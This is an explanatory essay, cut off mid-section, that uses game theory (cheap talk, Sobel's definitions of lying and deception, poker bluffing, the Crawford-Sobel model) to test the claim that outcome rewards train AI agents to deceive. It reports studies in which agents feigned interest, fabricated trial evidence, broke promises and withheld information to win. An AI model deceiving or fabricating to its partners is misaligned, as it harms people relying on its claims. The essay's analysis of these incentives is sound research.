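# Whether outcome rewards against partners select for deception: the game-theoretic arguments

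## The question, and the argument that success rewards breed deception

Reinforcement learning is a standard way of training AI systems. A program tries out behaviour, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. When the task is to bargain or persuade, the easiest thing to score is the result, such as whether the customer bought, how good the deal was, or whether the reviewer approved. An *outcome reward* is a training reward that depends only on the result with the partner, not on how the agent got it. It works like a salesman's commission and raises the same worry, that an agent rewarded only for the sale will learn to make false claims if they make the sale.

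Whether rewarding success breeds deception is partly a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision, and not all of their results support the conclusion of the commission story.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook's research lab, describes an early case with a trained program. The agent divided books, hats and balls with a partner who valued them differently. It first learned to imitate people from a collection of 5,808 negotiations, then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with its own share of the points as the reward. The researchers found that it feigned interest in items worth nothing to it so that it could later give them up as a "compromise", a tactic nobody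 had programmed.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, collected many such cases, from bluffs at poker to planned betrayals in the board game Diplomacy, and argued that deception is "especially likely to emerge" when developers train a system to win games with a social element. Peter Park explained to Courthouse News that "a deception-based strategy turned out to be the best way to perform well". In a later survey, also titled *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive once outside conditions trigger them. Both claims rest on the same basic reasoning.

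### The argument in five premises

Call the party who knows something and speaks the *sender*, and the party who hears the message and acts the *receiver*. A fact that bears on the payoffs and that only one of them knows is *private information*. The argument then runs:

1. The agent has private information.
2. Its interests differ from its partner's. In some situations the action that earns the agent its reward is not the one the partner would take if it knew the facts.
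3. The reward takes no account of truth.
4. False messages move the partner in the agent's favour, and further than honest ones would.
5. They go on doing so as the agent's habits change.

So training favours deception.

None of this requires the agent to have wishes. "Interest" is shorthand for which results score higher. Park and colleagues define deception in the same spirit, by a regular pattern of producing false beliefs in others, without assuming that the system has beliefs and goals of its own. (Lying and deceiving are not quite the same thing. Roughly, a liar says what it believes false, while a deceiver leaves the receiver with a worse belief than another available message would have.)

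The first three premises describe the task, so anyone can check them against the developers' account of the setup. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a larger model as the juror. The reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Premise 3 holds because neither term depends on whether the prosecutor's claims appear in the evidence.

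Some tests are designed so that all three premises hold. *Four Bridges* (2026) presents a game for measuring how readily language models deceive. Every agent is told to maximise its score, and the informed agent is also told that its knowledge is secret. The paper concedes that dishonesty is then a rational strategy, but adds, fairly, that it is still deceptive. It also warns that a model that treats the setting as a game may give less weight to the harm than it would in real use.

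Premise 2 can be false, in which case the argument fails. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives an example with two equally likely states in which the sender and receiver each earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state. Without messages, they each average 0.5. With two honest signals, they each earn 1, and a sender who lied would lower its own payoff.

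Premises 4 and 5 are different in kind. They are about the partner, and reading the reward function will not settle them.

### A seller and a used laptop

A seller has a used laptop that is sound with probability 0.3 and faulty otherwise. The seller knows which it is, but the buyer knows only the odds. The seller gains 1 from a sale whatever the laptop's condition, while the buyer gains 1 from buying a sound laptop and loses 1 from buying a faulty one. A buyer who believes the laptop is sound with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from buying, and so buys only if *p* is at least one half. Before the buyer decides, the seller says either "sound" or "faulty". Economists call such a message *cheap talk*, meaning that it is free to send, it binds nobody, and the buyer cannot verify it.

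Suppose first that the buyer believes every claim. An honest seller then sells only the sound laptops, which are 30% of the total, while a seller who always says "sound" sells every laptop. Switching from honesty to always saying "sound" raises the seller's average reward from 0.3 to 1 and changes the buyer's average result from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 0.4.

When the program has a faulty laptop, it gets a reward of 1 for answering "sound" and 0 for answering "faulty". Each training update therefore makes "sound" a little more probable, until the program gives that answer for every laptop. This policy is the seller's *best response* to this buyer, the strategy that earns the most given what the other party does.

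Now take a buyer who knows how the seller behaves and reasons by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let the seller say "sound" of every sound laptop and of a fraction *x* of the faulty ones. After hearing "sound", the buyer should believe that the laptop is sound with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The numerator is how often a sound laptop comes with that claim, and the denominator is how often the seller makes the claim overall. For an honest seller, *x* is 0 and the buyer's belief rises to 1. For a seller who always says "sound", *x* is 1 and the belief stays at 0.3. Buying would then lose 0.4 on average, so the buyer walks away and the seller, whose lie previously sold every laptop, sells none.

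| Seller's policy | Sales to a buyer who believes every claim | Sales to a buyer who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 30% |
| Always "sound" | 100% | 0% |

The right-hand column would be a case for honesty if the buyer noticed every change in the seller's habits at once. But a buyer who trusts the seller because of past honesty reacts to the word "sound" and cannot see that the seller's policy has changed. The seller can therefore gain by calling a faulty laptop "sound", so honesty is not stable when the buyer responds with trust.

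Game theorists instead look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. If the buyer trusts the seller, honesty fails the first condition, and constant lying fails the second because the buyer's trust no longer matches what the seller does. Both conditions hold if the seller says "sound" every time and the buyer ignores it. Equilibria in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them are called *babbling* equilibria, and every cheap-talk game has one.

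No cleverer arrangement would earn this seller anything. The buyer's beliefs after the various messages, weighted by how often the seller sends each, must average 0.3. So at least one message in use leaves the belief at 0.3 or lower, and the buyer doesn't buy after receiving it. If another message led to a sale even occasionally, the seller would always send that one instead, since messages are free and it wants the sale whatever the laptop's condition. Every message in use must therefore earn the same amount, which is zero.

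Both steps are special cases of a theory that the economists Lipnowski and Ravid published in 2020, about senders whose preferences do not depend on the facts. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) restates the equal-payoff condition. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) restates a companion result: the sender can attain a payoff only if the messages can be arranged so that every belief they produce supports at least that payoff. Beliefs that average 0.3 cannot all be 0.5 or more, which settles the laptop case in one line. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists the situation among the standard hopeless ones, where the sender always wants the same one of two actions and every equilibrium is uninformative. (Strictly, the seller could let a little information slip, moving the belief to 0.1 after one message and 0.4 after another. It would make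 no difference to the purchase.)

The example is extreme because the seller wants the sale in every state. When the two parties' interests overlap, cheap talk can sometimes convey information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticizes economists for alternating between two mistaken views: that communication generally leads to efficient results, and that cheap talk is never credible.

### Frozen partners and adapting partners

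In both columns of the table, the seller has the same reward (1 for a sale, 0 otherwise), the same private information and the same conflict of interest. Only the buyer's way of responding differs, and that difference turns constant lying from the best available policy into a worthless one. The argument depends on premises 4 and 5.

For an agent in training, the difference depends in practice on whether the partner also learns. A *frozen partner* is one that responds the same way throughout the agent's training. Garrido-Merchán points out that developers routinely treat the other parties as part of the environment, which is correct only when those parties are frozen. With a frozen partner, the agent has an ordinary optimisation problem, and improving the policy step by step amounts to computing a best response. With a partner that adapts, the responses the agent is optimising against change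 during training, as each additional lie leads the partner to trust the word "sound" a little less.

A frozen partner need not be gullible, though. If a frozen buyer never buys, both words earn the seller zero, so the seller has no reason to prefer either. Freezing the partner makes premise 5 true by construction but does not settle premise 4.

An agent's success can depend heavily on the partner it trained with, as a negotiator trained by Lewis and colleagues shows. They kept the training partner fixed because the dialogue drifted away from human language when both sides learned. Against this partner, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 points out of 10. Almost none of that gain carried over to negotiations with people, where the agent averaged 4.3, slightly less than the 4.7 of an agent trained only by imitation. It also reached agreement less often,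 in 67.3% of negotiations compared with 76.5%. These scores do not isolate the effect of deception, since stubborn bargaining alone might have driven people off.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Success rewards breed deception" can mean at least three things. The first is that a deceptive policy earns more reward than the best honest one against some particular partner. The second is that deception is equilibrium behaviour, meaning that it is still the agent's best response once the partner's beliefs have adjusted to it. The third is that a given learning procedure, from its actual starting point, ends up producing a deceptive policy.

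When the buyer is trusting, the first claim is true of the laptop seller and the second is false. In the babbling equilibrium, the seller calls every faulty laptop "sound", but these false statements mislead nobody and earn nothing. We can't infer from either case what a learning program would do when both sides start somewhere between the two.

Experiments with language models also show that a high rate of deception is poor evidence that deception raises an agent's payoff. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five identical models announced their plans and then played several games, including one modelled on diners tempted to order the expensive dish. In that game, GPT agents broke their commitments in 96.7% of trials and earned 2.00, the equilibrium payoff. Llama agents broke theirs about as often, in 98.4% of trials, but averaged 2.99.

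*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that rare alternatives cannot displace it once a population has adopted it. In the paper's experiment, agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based only on their public statements. After a session, an agent could reflect and rewrite its own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after such a revision, and it made false claims more often. This is decent evidence that deception can help agents win contracts from this client, and some evidence that agents come to adopt it. But it is no evidence that deception is stable, because the client never learned from the contracts it had misjudged and the agents revised their instructions only once.

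The same experiment shows that premise 4 does not always hold. In single bids without revision, telling the models that they could deceive raised the average number of false claims for all six, but changed no model's win rate by more than four percentage points.

The Old Bailey experiment tests the claim about training more directly. Wei and colleagues trained the smaller of their two main models for 100 steps against a stubborn juror, one who began at a 10% probability of conviction. The average shift in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86, and fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Under the same reward formula, the prosecutor was using false information by the end of training in 73% of trials against a neutral juror and in nearly all of them against a stubborn one, as premise 4 would lead one to expect. Only the prosecutor learned, however, so the experiment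 shows what training produces against a frozen partner and does not test the equilibrium claim.

When the researchers compared strategies across 8,800 runs, false information and misrepresentation were among those most closely associated with a larger shift, but so were some honest strategies, including plain logical appeal. The reward did not distinguish the honest strategies from the dishonest ones. Some of the fabrication was also not deceit, because the models sometimes accepted their invented claims when asked whether they were true. Versions from later in training accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions had. A prosecutor that cannot tell its inventions from the record is making false statements under an outcome reward, but it does not fit the argument's description of a sender who knows the truth and profits from misstating it.

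A similar reward has also produced something closer to honest advocacy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model more persuasive, and report that it learned to give more informative arguments and better calibrated claims. The comparison with the Old Bailey study is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the result casts some doubt on the claim that success rewards "inevitably" lead to deception.

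## Lying, deception, bluffing, concealment and vagueness told apart

Researchers who report how often AI agents deceive have counted different things. Wei and colleagues counted claims not found in the trial evidence, while *When Agents Lie* counted broken commitments. Both counts would miss an agent that misled its partner by keeping quiet, and would include a falsehood that nobody believed. The economist Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, offers definitions that distinguish a message's falsity, its effect on beliefs and the harm it does.

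### Sobel's definitions

A message can be true or a lie only if it has an accepted meaning. Sobel assumes that for every set of possible states of the world, the language has one message that everyone understands as "the true state is in this set". A message is a *lie* if the set it names excludes the true state, *true* if the set includes it, and *the whole truth* if the set includes only that state.

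Sobel defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, regardless of the audience or the speaker's intentions. Some philosophers would also require an intention to deceive. To defend his definition, Sobel cites an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who asked people to judge eight short stories. People most often called the statement a lie in the four stories where the speaker believed it to be false.

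Deception requires a model of the audience, because it depends on what the receiver believes after each message the sender could have sent. A message *m* is *deceptive* in a given state if some other message *n* would have left the true state with at least some probability, and

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*,

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *ρ* is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In other words, *m* leaves the receiver with the belief that *n* would have produced, diluted with something certainly false. With only two possible states, the condition becomes simple: a message is deceptive if another available message would have led the receiver to give the truth a higher probability.

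A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to an action with a higher payoff in the actual state.

The laptop example, in which the buyer starts at 0.3 and needs 0.5 to buy, shows how much the definitions differ. In every row below, the laptop is faulty and the seller knows it.

| Seller's message | How the buyer responds | Lie? | Deceptive? | Damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
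| "Sound" | Believes every claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sound" | Ignores every claim | Yes | No | No |
| "Sound" | Believes it is sound with probability 0.4 after "sound" and 0.1 after "faulty" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It is either sound or faulty" | Believes every claim | No | Yes | No |

The buyer who ignores the seller stays at 0.3, so the lie doesn't change the buyer's belief. Something similar happens in what Sobel calls puffery, where sellers inflate their claims and buyers discount them correctly. In the third row, the lie moves the buyer's belief away from the truth, but not far enough to cause a purchase.

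The last row shows deception without a lie. The seller's answer is true, but it leaves the buyer's belief that the laptop is sound at 0.3, whereas answering "faulty" would have lowered it to 0. The deception does no harm only because a buyer with a belief of 0.3 doesn't buy. If 60% of such laptops were sound, the buyer would buy after the same true answer and lose 1.

### When a speaker has to lie

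Sobel writes in his introduction that he identifies games in which "lying must arise in equilibrium". For cheap talk, he formally shows something weaker, that equilibria with lies always exist. Words in cheap talk have no fixed effect, so if the sender swaps two words throughout and the receiver swaps their interpretations to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same outcomes. Any equilibrium in which messages affect the receiver's action therefore has a counterpart in which the sender lies.

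That result covers when lies can occur. Sobel examines whether they must occur in the standard model of cheap talk, where the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose. In every equilibrium of that model, there is some chance that the sender does not tell the whole truth. But the sender never has to lie if the language has a word for every set of states. The sender can then reach any equilibrium outcome by being vague, naming a range that contains the true state instead of the state itself.

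The need to lie comes from a limited vocabulary. If the laptop seller can say only "sound" or "faulty", anything less than full honesty involves lying, and full honesty is not an equilibrium, as the first section showed. A seller who always says "sound" to a buyer who ignores it lies 70% of the time. If the seller can also say "It is either sound or faulty", and always says that instead, the rate of lying drops to zero while the buyer's beliefs, the sales and the payoffs stay the same.

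When the sender chooses between messages at random, words for sets of states may not be enough. An honest sender may need statements such as "it is sound with probability one half", and Sobel's general result assumes a language that contains them. He isn't sure what to call a false statement of this kind. A weather forecaster who announces a 5% chance of rain despite having information that puts it at 95% seems to be lying, but an observer may never be able to prove it.

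Even when honest messages are available, senders may not use them. Sobel describes work with Navin Kartik on a version of the standard model in which messages are ordered from low to high and a sender never sends a lower message in a higher state. Eliminating strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse leaves only one equilibrium. Senders in that equilibrium use only the highest messages, so they exaggerate systematically without deceiving anyone.

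### A bluff that works on a rational opponent

Deception can persist in equilibrium even if a rational receiver discounts whatever a sender habitually does, and poker is the standard example. Suppose the pot holds 1 unit and one player, the bettor, has a hand that is certain either to beat the opponent's or to lose to it. The bettor can bet 1 unit or check, which means declining to bet. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and then the better hand takes the pot and both bets.

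A bettor with the winner always bets. Let *q* be the share of all bets that are bluffs, made with the loser. An opponent who calls a bluff gains 2, the pot plus the bet, and one who calls a real winner loses 1. Calling therefore earns on average

2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1,

while folding earns 0. The two are equal when *q* is one third.

Now let *c* be the probability that the opponent calls. A bluff gains the pot of 1 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls, so it earns

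(1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*.

Checking with the loser earns 0, and the two are equal when *c* is one half.

Both numbers are fixed in equilibrium, unless winners are so common that the opponent would fold to every bet anyway. If fewer than a third of bets were bluffs, the opponent would always fold, and the bettor should then bluff with every losing hand. If more than a third were bluffs, the opponent would always call, and the bettor should stop bluffing. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the general formulas. Under these formulas, a bettor who has the winner a quarter of the time, for example, should bluff with one sixth of the losing hands. Bluffs are then one eighth of all hands and real winners are a quarter, so one bet in three is a bluff.

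The opponent's beliefs are correct on average. After a bet, the opponent thinks the bettor has the winning hand with probability two thirds, and two thirds of bets do come from winning hands. But a bettor with the losing hand has deceived the opponent in Sobel's sense, because a check would have revealed that hand.

The bluffs themselves earn nothing, but they make the opponent call winning hands. If the bettor never bluffed, the opponent would fold to every bet, and a winning hand would earn only the pot, for an average of 0.25 per hand. When the bettor sometimes bluffs, a winning hand earns 1 if the opponent folds and 2 if the opponent calls, which raises the average to 0.375. An agent rewarded only for chips would therefore have a reason to bluff even against an opponent who knew its strategy exactly. The laptop seller has no such reason, because it risks nothing by making a claim. A bet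 risks a unit, and that risk keeps bluffs rare enough for a bet to carry some information.

A bluff need not be a lie. Sobel notes that a bet is an indirect statement about the bettor's hand, and that natural language does not fix its meaning. He defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the sender would not make if the receiver knew the facts. Cheap-talk games therefore have no bluffs in equilibrium, because a receiver who already knows the facts responds the same way whatever the sender says.

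### Concealment, misleading truths and vagueness

Suppose the laptop seller knows about the fault and does not mention it. Whether this silence is deceptive depends on the baseline. It is not deceptive if the baseline is the buyer's prior belief, because that belief was 0.3 and has not changed. Sobel instead compares the buyer's belief with the one that another message would have produced, so silence is deceptive whenever the buyer would have believed an honest report.

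Sobel gives two reasons for rejecting the other baseline. It can classify a message as deceptive even when the message has no influence, as when a buyer who became far too optimistic on their own ignores the seller. It can also leave the sender with no way to avoid deceiving, whereas under Sobel's definition a sender with finitely many messages always has a strategy that does not deceive. The US Federal Trade Commission likewise accepts that omitting information can be deceptive, but it also requires a material effect on the consumer, so its definition includes what Sobel calls damage.

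A misleading truth goes further than silence because it moves the audience's belief in the wrong direction. "It started first time this morning" may be true of a laptop whose battery is about to fail. Psychologists call this *paltering*. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) point out in *Truth and Deception* that how a truth misleads depends on what the audience expects. If every applicant adds two points to a test score and every employer subtracts two, the lies inform employers correctly. An applicant who reports the real score is underrated by two points, so the true report deceives the employer.

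Bertomeu and Cheynel's model shows why the distinction between lying and deception matters when designing penalties. The sender is penalized separately for lying, which means departing from the message prescribed by the language, and for deception, which means leaving the receiver with an estimate different from the sender's own. The prescribed message contains noise, much as grades and past jobs are an imperfect record of ability. A higher penalty for lying reduces exaggeration, but the sender passes on more of the noise, so the receiver learns less. A higher penalty for deception leads the sender to filter out the noise, which makes the message more informative, but the sender also exaggerates more, in a way the receiver can predict. This tradeoff depends on the noise. Without it, a severe enough penalty for lying would bring the sender very close to full honesty.

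Vagueness is harder to judge because a vague message can be the most informative one the receiver would believe. A seller who knows a product is faulty and says "It is either sound or faulty" deceives a buyer who would have believed "It is faulty", but not one who would have ignored it.

Language models sometimes deceive by being vague rather than by lying. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out by the crew. Llama 3.2, by now an old model, played every role. They distinguished concealment, falsification and equivocation (vague or hedged statements that leave room for denial). Most of the deceptive speech was equivocation and outright falsification was rare, so counting only lies would have missed most of the deception. Deception increased under social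 pressure but was not reliably linked to winning.

### Does a fully expected falsehood still deceive?

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about signalling, uses fireflies to work through a dispute among philosophers. A firefly approaching a patch of forest will find a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then a predator evolves the same flash. A firefly that sees the predator's flash becomes certain that there is a mate and no predator, and gets eaten. Everyone can agree that this signal is deceptive.

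Over many generations, however, the prey species adapts to the new odds. Prey that see a flash now correctly believe that there is a 2/3 chance of a mate and a 1/3 chance of a predator. When a predator flashes, the prey's estimate of the danger rises from 1/6 to 1/3, towards the truth. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis conclude that the predator's signal is no longer deceptive, though it seems to be. By contrast, Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett define a signal's meaning by the situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. Mates and prey both benefit from finding each other, so the flash means "mate" and is still false when a predator sends it.

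Economists are similarly divided. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, treat deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs, which they say are incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis. Bertomeu and Cheynel agree at least that a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational receiver. Sobel replies that the sender can still use private information to mislead the receiver in a particular case, even if the receiver interprets messages correctly on average.

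The Fallis and Lewis position is flawed because it considers only whether the probability of the true state rose. A commenter on the essay gives a good counterexample. An object is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west, and two thirds of witnesses want to help the seeker find it. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's belief in north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because a hostile witness might say "south" when the object is in the north. But belief in south rises to 2/3, and the seeker walks the wrong way. The witness seems to have deceived the seeker, even though the seeker knew the odds.

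Poker presents a harder problem for the view that a signal doesn't deceive someone who expects it. If the bettor holds a losing hand three quarters of the time, a bluff can lower the opponent's estimate of the chance that the hand is a loser from 3/4 to 1/3. The bluff moves the opponent's belief away from the truth even though the opponent knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs.

Sobel's definition only partly supports Skyrms and Barrett, though. Suppose all predators flash the mating signal, and their only alternative is to stay dark, which the prey takes to mean that nothing is there. The prey then thinks a predator more likely after the flash than it would after darkness, so the flash is not deceptive. If the predator also had a flash of its own that the prey would recognise, using the mating signal would be deceptive. Whether a signal is deceptive thus depends on which others were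 available, which seems right for a definition meant to judge the sender's choice.

### How the definition changes the measured rate

Studies of language models rarely use Sobel's definition, which requires knowing what the receiver would have believed after messages that nobody sent. They use rules that are easier to apply:

- *Human Values Matter* (2026) tells its annotators to look for communication that contradicts an agent's own perception of the world, its state or its intentions. This is close to Sobel's lying, with intention added.
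- *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* counts any departure from a publicly announced action.
- *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports deception in 44% of competitive interactions at simulated art auctions, where the models themselves labelled tactics such as feigned disinterest.

The percentages these rules produce are not comparable, because an agent that announces an action in good faith and later chooses a different one counts as deceptive under the second rule but not the first.

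*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a scoring rule most clearly. In the study, agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could talk freely. The prompts gave each agent a goal in story form and never mentioned deception or strategy. Across 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, deception appeared in 28.65% of messages when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 21.65% when the goals were competitive and 19.31% when they were mixed.

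This seems to count against the premise that conflicting interests drive deception. It is also hard to reconcile with Sobel's proof that when sender and receiver want the same thing, no equilibrium message can damage the receiver. A sender therefore has nothing to gain from deceiving in that case.

The scoring complicates the comparison because it measures deception per message and so leaves out agents that send none. Competitive agents withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), the thesis that contains the same study, describes a classifier that checks each message against a log of the agents' discoveries, with a language model judging whether deception was premeditated.

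Counting deception per opportunity instead of per message does not solve this. An agent that has ten chances to speak, speaks twice and deceives once has a deception rate of 50% per message but 10% per opportunity, because its eight silences count as honest. In the study, the gap between aligned and competitive agents grew from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations when the researchers counted by opportunity. Aligned agents looked even worse, partly because the measure counted competitive agents' silences as honest.

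Among aligned agents, impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by 4.23 to 1, while among competitive agents premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by 4.01 to 1. Depending on the condition, between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message because the agent planned to withhold something instead. *When Agents Lie* found mostly premeditated false promises, but its rules required every agent to make an announcement. Agents that were allowed to stay silent mostly did so when they planned to deceive.

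Shi and colleagues' results therefore show that conflict is not necessary for false messages, at least from this model, but not that conflict reduces deception. Fabrication rose two- to sevenfold between early and late rounds as the settlement's resources ran down, and Shi concludes that deception tracked scarcity more closely than it tracked the alignment of goals. Conflict seems to have changed the form of the deception, from unplanned falsehood to planned withholding. None of the agents was trained on the outcomes of these conversations, so the study cannot settle what an outcome reward would select. A better test of the premise would record what each agent knew and what its partners believed after every opportunity to speak, including the ones it passed up.

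## Cheap talk between parties with different interests

The laptop seller could tell the buyer nothing useful because it wanted a sale whatever the laptop's condition. Most advisers' interests overlap more with those of the people they advise. A shop assistant helping a customer choose a new laptop may earn more on powerful machines but lose the commission if the customer returns one that is far too powerful. The assistant therefore wants the customer to buy slightly more than they need, so the best sale for the assistant still depends on what the customer needs.

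Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through when interests conflict only partly. In the most common version of their model, the sender knows a number *θ*, called the state, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here *θ* is how powerful a laptop the customer needs. The sender sends any message it likes, and the receiver then chooses an action *y*, the power of the laptop to buy. Their losses are:

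- receiver: (*y* − *θ*)²
- sender: (*y* − *θ* − *b*)²

The receiver wants the action *y* to equal *θ*, while the sender wants it to equal *θ* + *b*. The difference *b* between these two preferred actions is the *bias*, which is positive here and known to both parties. Neither party's loss depends on the message itself, so a program trained to reduce the sender's loss would have an outcome reward.

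### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the assistant always reports *θ* exactly and the customer buys accordingly. The assistant's loss is then *b*². By reporting *θ* + *b* instead, the assistant gets exactly the purchase it wants and loses nothing. (Near the top of the scale, where *θ* + *b* would exceed 1, reporting 1 still beats the truth.)

The customer can't fix this by subtracting *b* from every report, because the assistant would then add 2*b*. The assistant loses nothing by exaggerating further, so no fixed correction would last. A private code wouldn't help either. If the customer could work out *θ* exactly from the message, the assistant would respond to state *θ* by sending the message meant for *θ* + *b*.

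A sender with a small bias can still be honest if there are gaps between the possible states, but the smaller the gaps, the smaller the bias must be. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, gives an example with four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 does better by claiming 1/4, because the resulting action is only 1/16 from the sender's ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the sender would prefer to tell the truth, because the same lie would lead to an action further from the ideal.

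### How much the sender can convey

When *θ* can be any number, the sender can still convey it roughly by saying which of several ranges contains it, and the receiver can respond with the midpoint of that range. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, with a limited number of ranges. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

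With squared losses, there is a limit because any two actions that the receiver chooses in equilibrium must be at least 2*b* apart, and only a finite number of such actions fit between 0 and 1. For any two of these actions, *y* and a higher one *y*′, there is a state *t* at which the sender is indifferent between them, so its ideal action, *t* + *b*, is halfway between the two. The sender prefers *y* only in states below *t*, so the receiver chooses *y* only when the state is *t* or lower, and *y* can be no higher than *t*. This means *y* is at least *b* below the sender's ideal action at *t*, and *y*′ is at least *b* above it.

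The same indifference fixes the boundaries between the ranges. Call them *a*(0) = 0, *a*(1), and so on up to *a*(*N*) = 1. At the boundary *a*(*i*), the sender's ideal must be halfway between the midpoint of the range below and the midpoint of the range above:

*a*(*i*) + *b* = ½ × [(*a*(*i*−1) + *a*(*i*))/2 + (*a*(*i*) + *a*(*i*+1))/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*a*(*i*+1) = 2*a*(*i*) − *a*(*i*−1) + 4*b*.

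Each range is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. The sender always wants to overstate a little, so the receiver can believe a high claim only if it is vaguer than a low one.

If the lowest range has width *w*, the *N* widths add up to *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this must equal 1. Since *w* is positive,

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

An equilibrium with two messages is possible only if the bias is below 1/4, one with three only if it is below 1/12, and one with four only if it is below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. Even a bias of 0.01, which is 1% of the scale, allows at most seven messages.

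### An example with a bias of 0.1

When *b* is 0.1, two messages satisfy the condition, since 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, but three do not, since 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2. The lower range has width (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The assistant therefore says either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the customer buys a laptop of power 0.15 or 0.65.

If a customer needs exactly 0.3, the assistant would like them to buy 0.4. The two possible purchases, 0.15 and 0.65, are each 0.25 away from that, so the assistant is indifferent between them. It prefers 0.15 if the customer needs less than 0.3, and 0.65 if the customer needs more. The assistant therefore has no reason to depart from the rule, and the customer's beliefs are correct, though coarse.

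The assistant's messages are true as worded. They also aren't deceptive by Sobel's definition, because the only other message would have ruled out the true state. But some of them are damaging, because in states between 0.3 and 0.4 the customer would have been better off with a lie. For example, a customer who needs 0.35 hears "above 0.3" and buys 0.65, which is 0.30 too much. The false message "below 0.3" would have led to a purchase of 0.15, which is 0.20 too little.

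### What the conflict costs

The sender cannot raise the receiver's average action. For each message, the receiver chooses the average of the states in which the sender uses it, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the example, the customer buys 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, which averages to 0.5, the average need. Wolitzky notes that in any equilibrium of this model, the sender's average loss is the receiver's average loss plus *b*². Both lose equally from the missing information, and the sender also loses *b*² because of its bias.

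The average squared distance from the midpoint of a range of width *w* is *w*²/12, which gives the losses for the example:

| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Exact reports, believed | 0 | 0.010 |
| Sender decides, up to a limit of 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Before the sender learns *θ*, both parties would prefer exact reports to two coarse messages, and exact reports would cut the sender's loss by three quarters. But the sender can't credibly promise them, because once it knows *θ* it gains by exaggerating, and the receiver knows this. A sender with this reward would therefore accept a binding obligation to be honest if offered one before learning *θ*.

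The last row of the table comes from a rule, given in Wolitzky's lecture, for receivers who can bind themselves. The receiver lets the sender choose any action up to 1 − *b*. The receiver then usually gets an action that is 0.1 too high, but loses much less than it would by guessing from two coarse messages. At this level of bias, rational discounting protects the customer from exaggeration but does more harm than the exaggeration would. The rule works only if the receiver really gives up the decision. Otherwise, it would infer *θ* from the sender's choice and subtract 0.1.

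### When the receiver doesn't know the bias

The sender's inability to move the average depends on the receiver knowing the sender's bias. Suppose half of all assistants have no bias and half have a bias of 0.1, and customers can't tell them apart. In one equilibrium, assistants use two messages, which lead to purchases of about 0.20 and 0.70. Unbiased assistants send the higher message when the customer needs more than about 0.45, while biased ones send it when the customer needs more than about 0.35.

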